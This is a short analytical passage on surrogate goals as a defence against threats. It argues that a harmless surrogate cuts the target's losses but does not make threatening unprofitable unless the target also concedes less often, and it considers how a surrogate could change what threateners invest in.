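The surrogate goal prevents seven eighths of the target's loss, but the threatener gains as much as before. To make the investment unprofitable, the target also has to concede less often. It can't refuse only the harmless threat more often, because the threatener would then return to the harmful one. It needs a believable policy of usually refusing both threats, which is as hard to maintain as any other no-concessions policy.

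A surrogate goal might still change what threateners invest in. If the goal is to prevent money from being burned, anyone with money could threaten the target, so a threatener might no longer need the means to do real harm. That would avoid some destructive investment but let many more people make threats. The target could respond only to people who could otherwise have harmed it, but they would then still have a reason to acquire the means to harm it.
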